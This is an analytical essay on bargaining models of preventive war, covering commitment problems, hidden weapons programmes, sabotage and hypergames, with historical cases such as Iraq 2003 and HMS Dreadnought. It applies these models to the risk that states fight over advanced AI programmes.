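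The same mechanism appears in models of coups and civil wars. In one model that Powell discusses, a rich elite would lose little by overthrowing a democratic government during an economic crisis. The poor majority would like to promise years of low taxes, but the crisis will probably be over next year, and the majority would then have no reason to keep the promise. The elite therefore stages its coup during the crisis. In another model, rebels fight a temporarily weak government because they expect it to recover.

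In both of these models, the side that fights is the one with a temporary advantage. A state that has a technological lead but expects its rivals to catch up within months counts as the declining state, and it has the same reason as B to use its strength while it lasts. A fast shift in power can therefore tempt the laggard to attack if it expects the leader to pull away, or the leader to attack if it expects the laggard to catch up.

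### How fast is fast?

Krainin's *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017) showed that slow shifts in power can also cause war if they persist. Powell's condition suggests that gradual shifts are safe because it compares one period with the next. But B compares war now with the whole of the peace ahead, including the time after A has finished rising, and many small losses can add up to more than the losses from a war.

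This is easy to see in the province example. Suppose A's chance of winning rises steadily from p₀ to p_T over T years. Even if B holds the whole province until the shift is over, it will still choose war now if

δ^T × p_T(1 − d) > p₀(1 − d) + d

If A's chance of winning a war rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, B attacks whenever δ^T is above 0.8125, where δ is the states' discount factor and T is the number of periods the shift takes. The longest shift that still leads to war depends heavily on how patient the states are.

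| Value today of 1 received next year | Longest shift from 0.4 to 0.8 that causes war |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 year |
| 0.95 | 4 years |
| 0.98 | 10 years |
| 0.99 | 20 years |

So the two-step shift avoided war only because the states discounted the future by 10% a year. A government that discounted it by 2% would treat a ten-year change as sudden. Faster shifts are still more dangerous, other things being equal, but no particular speed is safe. Nobody has a good measure of how much governments discount the future.

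War here also depends on the limit on what A can hand over in one year. In the one-step case, A falls short by 0.56. If it could borrow that much and pay B immediately, it could repay the loan at about 0.06 a year out of its later share, and there would be no war. The lender would then have to trust A to repay, so the commitment problem would shift from B to the lender. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) finds that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely, which fits this account, and supports the finding with data on pairs of major powers from 1816 to 1992. Its other main result is that less probable but more extreme shifts in power are the most dangerous. This would raise the risk of war if AI capabilities arrive in large, unpredictable steps, as OpenAI's chief scientist describes.

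The more destructive a war would be, the harder the condition is to satisfy. If war would destroy more than half of the prize no matter when the states fought, no shift could satisfy the condition, even one that took A from certain defeat to certain victory. This might seem to rule out preventive war between nuclear powers.

But it assumes that a later war would be as destructive as a war now. Suppose instead that from next year A could take the entire province without fighting, which is roughly what people mean by a decisive strategic advantage. Peace is then worth only 1 to B, its income from this year. War now is worth 0.6 × (1 − d) × 10, which is more than 1 as long as war destroys less than five-sixths of the total. B would choose even a war that destroyed four-fifths of the total, because that war would be worth 1.2 to B.

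The same calculation shows how little A would have to promise, if only B could believe it. When a war now would destroy four-fifths, a guaranteed 2.3% of the province each year from next year on is enough to make B prefer peace. The more destructive the war, the smaller the guarantee that would prevent it. (How a state might make such a guarantee credible is a separate problem.)

All of this assumes that B cares only about its expected share. A government that would risk almost anything to avoid being at another state's mercy might attack sooner than these numbers imply, and one that cared a great deal about keeping its population alive might never attack.

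### First strikes and strategic territory

Relative strength can also change because of who moves first. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than have an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Repeated encounters don't help, because a gunslinger who wrongly trusts the other even once may be killed.

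Powell shows that a first-strike advantage also creates a shift in power. Suppose A wins with probability p + f if it attacks first and p − f if B does. If B keeps talking instead of attacking, A can attack first, and A's probability of winning rises by 2f, from p − f to p + f. For patient states, peace therefore fails when 2f(1 − d) > d, where d is the share that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth and p is 0.5, peace fails once the side that attacks first wins more than 62.5% of the time.

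A smaller first-strike advantage still narrows the range of divisions that neither side would attack to change. If f is 0.1, that range shrinks from 0.20 of the province to 0.04. Fearon thinks this is the more realistic danger. European leaders in July 1914 had extreme views about the benefits of striking first, yet they had been at peace with the same weapons before that summer. In his view, first-strike advantages mostly make other causes of war harder to manage, because they leave fewer settlements that both sides would accept.

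Some of what people call offensive advantages work differently. If attacking merely takes fewer resources than defending, Fearon finds that the range of stable settlements narrows but no commitment problem arises. If new weapons make battles more decisive, whichever side wins, war may become less likely, because states that care mainly about survival will fear total defeat more.

Concessions can also shift power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns might have given them up if they hadn't expected him to use the islands to demand more. They refused, and the two countries fought the Winter War.

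Fearon proved in a later model that bargaining over strategic territory does not always risk this kind of spiral. If each small concession changes the odds of victory only slightly, the two sides never fight. One makes a long series of small demands and the other keeps giving in. War requires a jump in the odds, as when the territory at stake includes a mountain pass that greatly improves the chances of whoever holds it.

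The size of the jump needed to cause war depends on which state has the bargaining power. If the dissatisfied state makes all the offers, any jump can lead to war between patient states. If the state that has to concede makes the offers, Powell finds that the jump has to exceed d/(1 − d), which is again 0.25 when war destroys a fifth (d = 0.2). A state with more bargaining power keeps more of the surplus from peace, so it can absorb a larger loss before war looks better.

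Advanced chips resemble strategic territory in that a state that obtains them can use them to become stronger. Exporters can divide chip sales into very small portions, which on this account should make bargaining over them safer. Small portions no longer have this advantage if reaching a certain quantity of chips lets the buyer build a much more powerful system.

### Factions at home, and the cost of staying armed

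So far each state has acted as a single decision-maker. Powell also considers a government whose leaders are more likely to stay in power if they fight and win. Suppose state A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and war again destroys a fifth of the resources. The faction in power has a 50% chance of keeping office if it settles, but a 90% chance if it fights and wins. The faction that holds office must give the other a fifth of the state's resources.

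Here, a shift in power within A causes a war between A and another state. If A were a single person, it would accept any share of the province above 0.48. But the faction in power wants at least 0.71 and the other state will concede at most 0.68, so no deal is possible, although both countries as a whole would gain from one. A's opposition could make a deal possible by promising the leaders a good income after they lose office, but the leaders have no reason to believe that promise.

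Powell's other mechanism can lead to war without any shift in power. Deterrence costs money every year, and a state might decide that eliminating its rival would be cheaper than arming against it forever. If both states are very patient, at least one prefers war when it would destroy a smaller share of their combined resources than the two together spend on arms. This holds even before counting any benefit from preparing for war and attacking first. For example, if each state spends a tenth of the combined resources on arms, at least one would prefer a war that destroys less than a fifth of them.

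President Eisenhower seems to have considered this in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. He wrote to his Secretary of State that the cost of keeping ahead indefinitely might "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". He apparently expected deterrence to work but worried about its cost. An arms race that takes a growing share of both economies creates the same pressure, even if neither side gains on the other.

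### Why do these wars end?

If B goes to war because it can't trust A's promises, it is unclear why B would stop before destroying A. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, point out that most wars do stop earlier. Of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, 67 ended while both sides were still able to fight. If a commitment problem caused those wars, something must have solved it during the fighting. Otherwise, peace was possible despite the problem, so the problem can't have been the cause.

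In their model, two states with limited resources fight a series of battles and can negotiate before each one. Every battle uses up resources and may cause one side to collapse. A state that holds back while the other attacks bears the whole risk of collapse for that round, so a surprise attack brings a large advantage. Both states have complete information, and either can break an agreement and attack.

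A state could deter a surprise attack by threatening a long, destructive war in response. But both sides want to settle as soon as they can, so neither believes the other would fight for long, and deterrence fails. Fighting gradually destroys the resources that made further fighting worthwhile. Eventually neither side would gain enough from another surprise attack to justify one, and they can agree to stop.

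In Leventoğlu and Slantchev's model, states at war can make peace only at particular moments, often when both are near exhaustion. By then each may be worse off than if it had given up the whole prize at the beginning. Leventoğlu and Slantchev conclude that a large, rapid shift in power isn't sufficient for war, because the size of the shift depends partly on the strategies the states choose. A full explanation has to show why they didn't choose strategies that would have made it smaller.

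This weakens Powell's result less than it may seem to, because the shift they study comes from surprise and lasts only until the next opportunity to attack. If a state is about to become much stronger permanently, a few battles might slow or stop its growth by destroying the factories or laboratories behind it. But they might not affect the growth, and then exhaustion today does little to reassure the state's rival about next year.

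### Tests in the laboratory and in the historical record

It is hard to tell from historical data what leaders expected or how patient they were. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley controlled both by having 72 student volunteers play Fearon's game for money. One player in each pair proposed how to divide a prize of 1, and the other could accept or reject. If the other player rejected the offer, each paid 0.2 and a lottery decided who won the whole prize. The proposer's chance of winning the lottery was 0.3 in the first round and 0.7 in every later round.

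Half the volunteers played with a 70% chance of another round after each one, and half with a 30% chance. In Fearon's version of the game, the declining player should reject every first offer if δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the proposer's early and later chances of winning, c is the declining player's cost of fighting, and δ here is the chance of another round. At 70%, the left side is 0.19 and the right side is 0.018, so everybody should fight. At 30%, the left side is negative, and the proposer should offer about 0.73, which the other player should accept.

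Everyone played through the whole set of opponents twice. The table gives the percentage of first-round offers that players rejected.

| Offers | First time, 70% chance of continuing | First time, 30% | Second time, 70% | Second time, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54 | 55 | 63 | 51 |
| 0.5 or more | 48 | 38 | 61 | 45 |
| 0.7 or more | 43 | 24 | 61 | 35 |

With experience, players rejected more offers when the future was likely to matter. The evidence for this is weak across all offers (p = 0.08 in a one-sided test), but for generous offers the difference is large and clear. Although a longer future usually helps players cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, here it led to more fighting, as greater patience does in the province example.

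The theory is much less successful at predicting exact rejection rates. It predicted 100% in one group and close to zero in the other. Some of the rejections in the 30% group make sense, because the average offer there was 0.63 even the second time, well below 0.73. But players also rejected about a third of the offers of 0.7 or more. To test whether understanding the game mattered, Tingley ran it with students before and after a lecture on repeated games. Those who had heard the lecture were 9 percentage points more likely to reject first offers, but the margin of error includes zero.

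Tingley varied how long the game was likely to last, but every pair faced the same sudden jump from 0.3 to 0.7. The experiment therefore supports what the theory implies about patience, but provides little evidence about whether a slower shift would have prevented war. The subjects were also students playing for about $20, so the results may not apply to governments deciding whether to start a war.

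Leaders' expectations before real wars are hard to measure. Comparing states' strength before and after a shift shows what happened, which may differ from what leaders expected. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, therefore built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power and used its forecasts as a proxy for leaders' expectations. They found that the higher a state's expected chance of winning a future war, the more likely the other state in the pair was to start a war against it. This supports the preventive motive, though a state can have a high expected chance of winning without rising fast.

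The larger problem is that power may never have shifted fast enough for Powell's condition to explain many wars. Powell suggested that differences in economic growth are too small to shift power that fast, but admitted that it is very hard to choose realistic numbers for such a simple model. He thought the direct evidence for the mechanism was strongest in legislatures, where an election can transfer power overnight. For example, fiscal conservatives in American states were more likely to propose a line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out single spending items, when they were politically weak and didn't expect to control the legislature for long.

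Monteiro and Debs (2018) likewise call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare" in *An Economic Theory of War*. This is less reassuring given Krainin's result that patient states may fight over slower shifts. Military shifts can also be much faster than economic ones, although governments often choose whether to begin them and sometimes hide them.

The old growth rates may also be a poor guide to AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, applies Fearon's argument to a state that is close to building superintelligence, and concludes that the commitment problem creates a significant risk of war before the state builds it. The logic is sound if the rival expects to lose nearly everything soon afterwards. But followers are still only months behind the leader, so a government would need strong evidence that the leader was about to pull far ahead before war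 now looked better than waiting.

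## What if the shift is a choice that can be hidden, detected or stopped?

Powell's condition takes the shift in power as given, but a government usually has to decide to build a new weapon, and a rival that finds out may be able to stop it. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro found that if the rival can see this decision perfectly, there is no war, even if the shift would have been large and rapid. The state doesn't start building because it expects the rival would attack if it did. War becomes possible when states can build in secret.

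### Building under threat of attack

Debs and Monteiro's game has a target, which can build a new capability, and a deterrer, which may attack to prevent it. If A is the target and B the deterrer, the moves are:

1. A decides whether to build, at a cost k.
2. If A is building, B finds out with probability s. If A isn't building, B finds nothing.
3. B either attacks or offers A a division of whatever they dispute.
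4. A accepts the offer or fights.
5. If A has built the capability and there has been no war, A is stronger from the next period on.

We can apply this game to the province that yields 1 a year, with the same discounting and cost of war (a fifth of the province's value). Here, A's chance of winning rises from 0.4 to 0.8 next year only if A builds. B makes the offers, so it gives A only what A could get by fighting.

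| | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| A doesn't build, and there is peace | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| B attacks this year | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| A builds, and B doesn't attack | 6.08 | 3.92 |

Building lowers A's payoff by k. B will attack any programme it sees, because attacking gives it 4.8 and not attacking gives it 3.92. If B is sure to see the programme, A would lose k and face a war without gaining anything, so A doesn't build.

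If A builds without B noticing, A gains 2.88 and B loses the same amount. If B attacks when A isn't building, B gives up 2. If q is B's estimate of the chance that A has a hidden programme, B attacks without evidence when q × 2.88 > 2, or when q is above 69%.

Suppose that building costs A 0.5. If B would discover at least 83% of programmes, A's chance of success doesn't justify the cost, and the threat of war still deters A. If B would discover only half of them, both states act randomly in equilibrium, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options. This is because A would always build if B never attacked without evidence, and B would then always attack, even without evidence. But if B always attacked, A would have no reason to build, and B would then have no reason to attack.

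| B discovers half of all programmes | War destroys a fifth | War destroys a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| A builds | 82% | 47% |
| B attacks if it has no evidence | 65% | 69% |
| War of any kind | 80% | 76% |
| War although A isn't building | 12% | 37% |

These rates of war are far above anything in the historical record, partly because A's chance of winning can double in a year. Comparing the columns is more informative. When war is less damaging, A builds less often, but B attacks on weaker suspicion, so wars by mistake become three times as likely. Debs and Monteiro prove more generally that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that isn't building anything. This helps explain why strong states sometimes attack weak ones on poor evidence.

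Better detection reduces the chance of a mistaken war before it reduces the overall chance of war. With the costlier war, if B discovers 80% of programmes, the chance of a mistaken war falls to 1%, but the chance of any war is still 77%. Both chances fall to zero when B discovers about 83% of programmes.

### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro read the American invasion of Iraq as a war of this kind. The Bush administration had no conclusive evidence of an Iraqi nuclear programme. But after the attacks of September 2001 it thought a nuclear-armed Iraq would be very dangerous, and it expected to win a war quickly and cheaply. It therefore didn't have to be sure that the programme existed before it invaded. The invading army took Baghdad in three weeks. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to look for the weapons, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

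On this reading, it is hard to say how much the United States should have learned from inspections that found nothing. Less than two weeks before the invasion, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Suppose the administration had started out 80% sure that a programme existed. If inspectors had a 50% chance of finding a real one, finding nothing should have lowered that estimate to 67%. If they had a 90% chance, it should have fallen to 29%. In the example where war destroys a tenth, B attacks at anything above 31%, so the case for war depended on how likely the inspectors were to find a real programme.

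David Lake, in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010), doubted that a model of rational governments could explain so much. He argued that both sides held on to mistaken beliefs, and that the Americans gave too little thought to the cost of governing Iraq after the war. If so, the model may correctly describe how the administration reasoned from its estimates without explaining where those estimates came from.

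### Programmes that may never succeed

In Debs and Monteiro's game, a programme always works if B leaves it alone, but real programmes stall, sometimes for decades. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe model a state that invests over many periods without knowing when it will succeed, while its rival receives imperfect intelligence about the state's efforts and progress.

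The rival now has a reason to wait even when it knows about the programme, since a war might turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose A has a known programme with a chance h of succeeding this year, and B can still attack next year if it fails. If A gives B the whole province in the meantime, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × (4.8 − 1.2h) to B, which is more than attacking now is worth if h is below 48%. If B gets only its usual 0.68, it attacks once h passes 19%. A can therefore delay an attack with concessions, but it has to concede more as it gets closer to success.

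B's estimate of h can be wrong in either direction. In 2003 the United States attacked Iraq over a weapons programme that no longer existed. In the 1940s it underestimated Soviet progress. American intelligence put the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb at mid-1953, and the CIA repeated this estimate in September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union had tested one.

Bas and Coe's earlier article, *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012), compares the danger of war before and after one state gets the new weapon. If one state already has it, war is more likely when its rival getting it too would probably cause a large and lasting shift in power. If neither has it, war is more likely when one expects to get it much sooner than the other, and when both expect whichever gets it first to start a war anyway. One of their examples is the Musket Wars in New Zealand, in which Māori groups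 that had obtained firearms early attacked those that had not.

### Slowing a rival down

B can launch limited attacks that slow a rising state without trying to defeat it, rather than fight a full-scale war or do nothing. Peter Schram (2021) found in *Hassling* that these attacks can prevent a larger war.

Suppose that by sabotaging A's programme, B can hold A's future chance of winning to 0.7 instead of 0.8. Peace can then be worth as much as 4.96 to B, against 4.8 for war. If the sabotage lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, B still slightly prefers peace. A is worse off than if B had left it alone, but its payoff of 4.94 is well above the 3.2 it would get from war. Both sides have reason to accept this hassling rather than go to war, so a series of small attacks may be evidence that deterrence has partly worked.

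A can also hold itself back. Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, model a rising state that can remove barriers to trade with its rival. Removing them increases what the two can divide, but also what the declining state could win in a trade war. The rising state may therefore keep some barriers, although both would be richer without them. Liu and Wen apply this to China, whose entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001 removed many barriers, and to the trade war that the United States began in 2018. The order of events fits the model, though much else changed in between.

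Hassling works only if the attacker can find the programme and if the attack really slows it down. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons, and that the attack led Iraq to begin a much more determined programme in secret. Foreign intelligence services missed most of it until inspectors arrived after the 1991 Gulf War. An attack on a visible programme can therefore turn it into a hidden one, which in Debs and Monteiro's model is the kind that leads to war by mistake. (Whether states should adopt sabotage as a standing policy toward AI is a separate matter.)

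### Showing a capability or keeping it secret

So far A has wanted secrecy only until its programme is finished. Once A has a working capability, it has to decide whether to reveal it. A secret capability can't deter anyone or win concessions, but a rival that learns about it can start looking for a countermeasure.

In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long (2020) argue that whether a state hides or reveals a capability depends on how easily it could replace the capability and how the adversary is likely to respond. A state can reveal a capability with less risk if it has other ways to do the same job, or if its rival couldn't do much about it. One example they discuss is Canopy Wing, a 1980s American project to disrupt Soviet military command. It depended on weaknesses that the Soviet Union could have corrected if it had known about them, and American servicemen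 spying for East Germany revealed it.

The province example shows why such secrets are dangerous. Suppose A has secretly found a way of fighting that raises its chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.8, and B could counter it within a year of learning about it. If A attacks now, it can expect 6.4. If A reveals the method, it has only one year to bargain with that advantage. Even if B gave A the whole province for that year and then the best terms B would accept, A would get 1 + 0.9 × 5.2 = 5.68. A therefore does better by attacking, and B may not have known there was a reason to negotiate.

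If B could never counter the method, A could demonstrate it and receive 0.64 of the province every year without a fight. An actor therefore has the most reason to use the secrets that would lose the most value if revealed. Many cyberweapons fall into this group because they rely on software flaws that the victim can repair.

### Is fast, visible progress safer than slow, murky progress?

All these results depend on what rivals can see, which is also central to a dispute in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues. Sarah Kreps argues that the world would be safer if AGI arrived quickly and in plain view. She compares the alternative to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while knowing little about each other's capabilities and limits. AI could be worse, because rivals can't see progress inside code and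 private data centres. The longer this uncertainty lasts, the more chances they have to misjudge one another.

Kreps also expects AGI to help once it exists. She imagines governments using it to simulate a crisis and find out how a rival might interpret a blockade or new sanctions. If their simulations gave similar answers, they would have a common basis for diplomacy.

Miles Brundage thinks the race is dangerous because of its speed. He notes that companies used to hold back some finished models for many months, but outside testers now often get only days or weeks for testing. During the Cold War, the superpowers had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and to build military contacts, whereas the balance in AI could change within weeks or months. Like Karl Mueller, Brundage worries that fear of a rival's progress could prompt an attack. He also describes a "flash war",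 in which automated systems react to each other faster than people can intervene.

This disagreement arises partly because Kreps changes two things at once. Debs and Monteiro's result supports her on visibility, but for a different reason. In their model, a visible programme is safe because the rival can threaten to stop it. If A could build AGI openly and B could do nothing about it, B would still lose from the shift, even if it fully understood what was happening.

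Speed can also make a programme harder to detect. Suppose B has a 10% chance each month of discovering A's programme. If the programme takes two years, B has a 92% chance of finding it in time, which is enough to deter A in the example above. If it takes six months, the chance is only 47%. Kreps assumes that key governments can follow progress through published test results and the amount of computing that companies use. She admits that a state that opens up may lose out to one that doesn't, and a fast race would increase that concern.

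On the other hand, a slow transition gives accidents more time to happen. A 1% annual risk of war over twenty years adds up to 18%, whereas a 5% annual risk over three years adds up to 14%. Kreps could be right even if each year of a fast race were several times as dangerous as a year of a slow one. Nobody has good estimates of either annual risk. Slow, visible progress does best in the models, and Brundage calls for something similar, with common safety standards and outsiders to verify that states and companies follow them.

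How visible AI progress is depends partly on the observer. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) expects China to follow American projects closely, because it has capable spies and the projects' security is probably too weak to keep them out. But IAPS also says that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. China could therefore have excellent information about a project and still not see it as a threat.

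The opposite mistake, a false alarm, is also possible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. They repeatedly treated a private company's capabilities as part of American state power. B never gets a false alarm in Debs and Monteiro's game, but a new commercial AI product might cause one. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), the RAND analyst Michael Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

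### Why the United States kept its bombs at home

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons and knew the Soviet Union was trying to build them. If large, foreseeable shifts in power generally cause preventive wars, this would have been an obvious time for one.

Some Americans did propose attacking the Soviet Union, but the United States had limited means to do so, even with a monopoly on atomic bombs. It had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, and it had sent most of its army home. In May 1949 a committee of senior officers estimated that dropping 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities would kill 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30–40%. The committee concluded that this would neither force the Soviet Union to surrender nor stop its army from advancing into western Europe.

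The threat also seemed distant, since intelligence analysts expected the first Soviet bomb in 1953. In Bas and Coe's terms, h was low and the losses from war would have been high, so waiting made sense. Moral objections mattered too. NSC 68, a major review of American strategy from April 1950, rejected preventive war because it might not work and because many Americans would find it repugnant.

Because so many reasons favored the same outcome, the case can't show which of them was decisive. It does show that a monopoly on a revolutionary weapon isn't enough to cause a war. It is less reassuring about a capability that would let its owner disarm a rival quickly, because the United States had no such capability.

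### Germany and HMS *Dreadnought*

Britain launched the battleship HMS *Dreadnought* in February 1906, four months after starting to build it. It carried ten 12-inch guns where most battleships had four, and its steam turbines made it faster than any of them. Older battleships, including Britain's own, suddenly looked obsolete.

Germany had already worried about a preventive attack on its own fleet. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who was in charge of building it, spoke of a "danger zone", the years when the fleet would be large enough to alarm Britain but too small to defend itself. In 1904 Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, suggested to King Edward VII that Britain should destroy the German fleet in harbour. The king thought the idea was mad, and Britain tried to outbuild Germany instead.

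Germany responded to *Dreadnought* by redesigning its own battleships to match. It laid down its first four dreadnoughts in 1907 and began widening the Kiel Canal so they could pass through. In 1908 it raised its building rate to four large warships a year, and the next year a frightened British public demanded that Britain build eight. When war began in August 1914, Britain had 22 dreadnoughts and Germany had 15.

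Here, a sudden and public advance in technology led to an expensive arms race rather than a preventive war. But *Dreadnought* was unlikely to be a decisive capability. Britain had only one at first, other navies were already planning similar ships, and any country with large shipyards could build its own. If anything, it gave Germany a chance to catch up, because Britain's large lead in older battleships now counted for less. The case is most useful as a guide to capabilities that rivals can see and copy within a few years.

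### Attacks on nuclear programmes

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, 2010) collects cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked, or considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of countries without nuclear weapons. The table lists some of the best-known cases, including two attacks after 2000.

| Programme | What other states did |
|---|---|
| Germany | Allied commandos and bombers attacked its heavy-water supply in Norway, 1942–44 |
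| Soviet Union | American officials discussed preventive war in the late 1940s |
| China | The United States considered an attack, 1963–64 |
| Iraq | Iran bombed the Osirak reactor in 1980, Israel destroyed it in 1981, and the United States bombed nuclear sites in 1991 |
| Pakistan | India considered an attack in the early 1980s |
| Iran | Iraq bombed the Bushehr reactor several times, 1984–88; Israel and the United States bombed enrichment sites in 2025 |
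| North Korea | The United States considered an attack in 1994 |
| Syria | Israel destroyed a reactor in 2007 |

Of these eight programmes, other states attacked four and decided against attacking the other four. Around thirty countries have explored or pursued nuclear weapons, so most programmes never came under attack. Many of the attacks were part of wars that had started for other reasons. Israel's strikes of 1981 and 2007 were closer to purely preventive attacks, and neither led to a full-scale war.

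Fuhrmann and Kreps found three conditions that made states more likely to attack a nuclear programme or consider doing so: a violent history with the other country, a highly autocratic government in that country, and strongly diverging foreign policies. Power alone therefore doesn't explain who attacks whom. Britain's first nuclear test in 1952 also shifted power, but no American planner wanted to bomb British reactors.

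These counts probably understate how much the threat of attack matters. If Debs and Monteiro are right, some governments never started a programme because they expected someone to attack it, and those cases don't appear in any list of attacks. The counts are also a poor guide to conflict between major powers, because the two leading countries in AI both have nuclear weapons and none of the four countries attacked did.

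### Would states attack an AGI programme?

Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They conclude that the absolute probability of war is low, and that preventive war is more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

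According to the newsletter Import AI, the later version considers four main variables:

- what sort of shift in power a state expects
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- whether the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable

The risk is higher if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and highest if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's advantage to last.

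The earlier models suggest why a state with AGI might be readier to attack than one trying to catch up. Before anyone has AGI, the laggard would have to start a war over a technology that might take another decade or turn out to be less powerful than expected. In Bas and Coe's terms, it doesn't know h or the size of the shift. Once a state has AGI, it knows that the technology works and what a rival could do with it. It may also have better ways to attack, which would lower the cost of preventive war. In the province example, halving the cost of war lowered the level of suspicion B needed to attack from 69% to 31%.

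But a leader has reason to attack only if it expects its rival to catch up and thinks this will matter a great deal. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that first-mover advantages in war would be smaller than many people assume, because opponents adapt and because even a perfect intelligence would face the ordinary difficulties of fighting a major power. Leaders who accepted this argument would have less reason to race in secret or to attack.

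Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that a laggard would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to stop a rival from building it. Cyberattacks might not stop the rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country over an activity that looks harmless. They still think a government might take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see that a rival's AI was improving itself very quickly. An AI race could also make war over Taiwan more likely, because the island produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

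Other researchers think the danger is greater. Patell and Guest place a related article by Burdette and three RAND colleagues at the low end of current estimates, and the proponents of deterrence by sabotage at the high end. None of these assessments is based on a case in which a government considered attacking another's AI programme, so they depend heavily on what each researcher thinks leaders will come to believe.

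Those beliefs create a dilemma for anyone who advises governments. Import AI points out that officials who understand how powerful AGI could be can prepare for it better, but that understanding could also persuade them that an attack is worth the risk.

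## How can a model include a move that nobody has thought of?

In Debs and Monteiro's game, B may not know whether A is building a new capability, but it knows what the capability is and how much stronger it would make A. A government worried about advanced AI often knows neither of these things. Game theorists use different models for moves that one side has never imagined than for changes that both sides can list beforehand.

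### Changes that both sides can list

The standard tool for modeling foreseeable change is the stochastic game, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. The game is always in one of several states. In each period the players choose moves and collect payoffs, and the game then passes to another state with probabilities that depend on the current state and the players' moves. Shapley proved that when one player's gain is the other's loss, both have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state. Later work showed that equilibria also exist with more players and other payoffs. But as *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* notes, the model requires all the probabilities in advance.

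Suppose B makes the offers over the province that yields 1 a year, and both sides know that each year A's probability of winning a war has a 5% chance of jumping permanently from 0.4 to 0.8. A would settle for 0.32 a year if no jump were possible, but the possibility makes it willing to accept as little as 0.176 until the jump happens, because peace preserves its chance of a much better deal later. A's smaller share before the jump offsets the larger share it can expect afterwards, so B's prospects are worth 6.8 in total, the same as if A could never grow stronger.

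If B has never thought of the jump, it keeps offering 0.32. A accepts, and B's prospects are really worth about 5.8. Because of the omission, B loses about a tenth of everything at stake, even though the two sides never fight.

### When the players see different games

The economist George Shackle complained in 1972 that game theory left out surprise, because it assumed that every player had the knowledge of "a chess player of super-human intellectual range". In 1977 Peter Bennett proposed the hypergame, which drops that assumption.

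*A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) defines a hypergame as a collection of games, one for each player. Each game represents that player's beliefs about who is involved, what moves each participant can make, and how each ranks the outcomes. In the paper's example, two people play rock-paper-scissors, but one doesn't know that scissors is an option. Paper can't lose in the game this player sees, so the player chooses it and loses to scissors. Bennett would have called this a strategic surprise.

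In a first-level hypergame, no player suspects that the others see a different game. In a second-level hypergame, at least one player does and can exploit the difference. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who knows that the opponent has never heard of scissors can count on the opponent to play paper, and so has a reason not to mention scissors.

Bennett and Malcolm Dando applied the idea to the fall of France in 1940. The French high command expected the main German attack to come through the Belgian plain and sent its best armies there, while most of the German tanks came through the Ardennes forest. In the hypergame, the French don't see the Ardennes as a German option. But in 1938 a French general, André-Gaston Prételat, had run an exercise in which a German force crossed the Ardennes and reached the river Meuse in 60 hours, and his superiors thought he was too pessimistic.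 As with Blackett and the small hydrogen bomb, somebody had thought of the move, and the people in charge gave it too little weight.

Players can hold different views of the game for a long time without finding out. *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (2018) points out that a hypergame can be stable if every player does what the others expect, even for mistaken reasons, because no one then has a reason to reconsider. Two states might stay at peace for decades with different ideas of what a war between them would involve.

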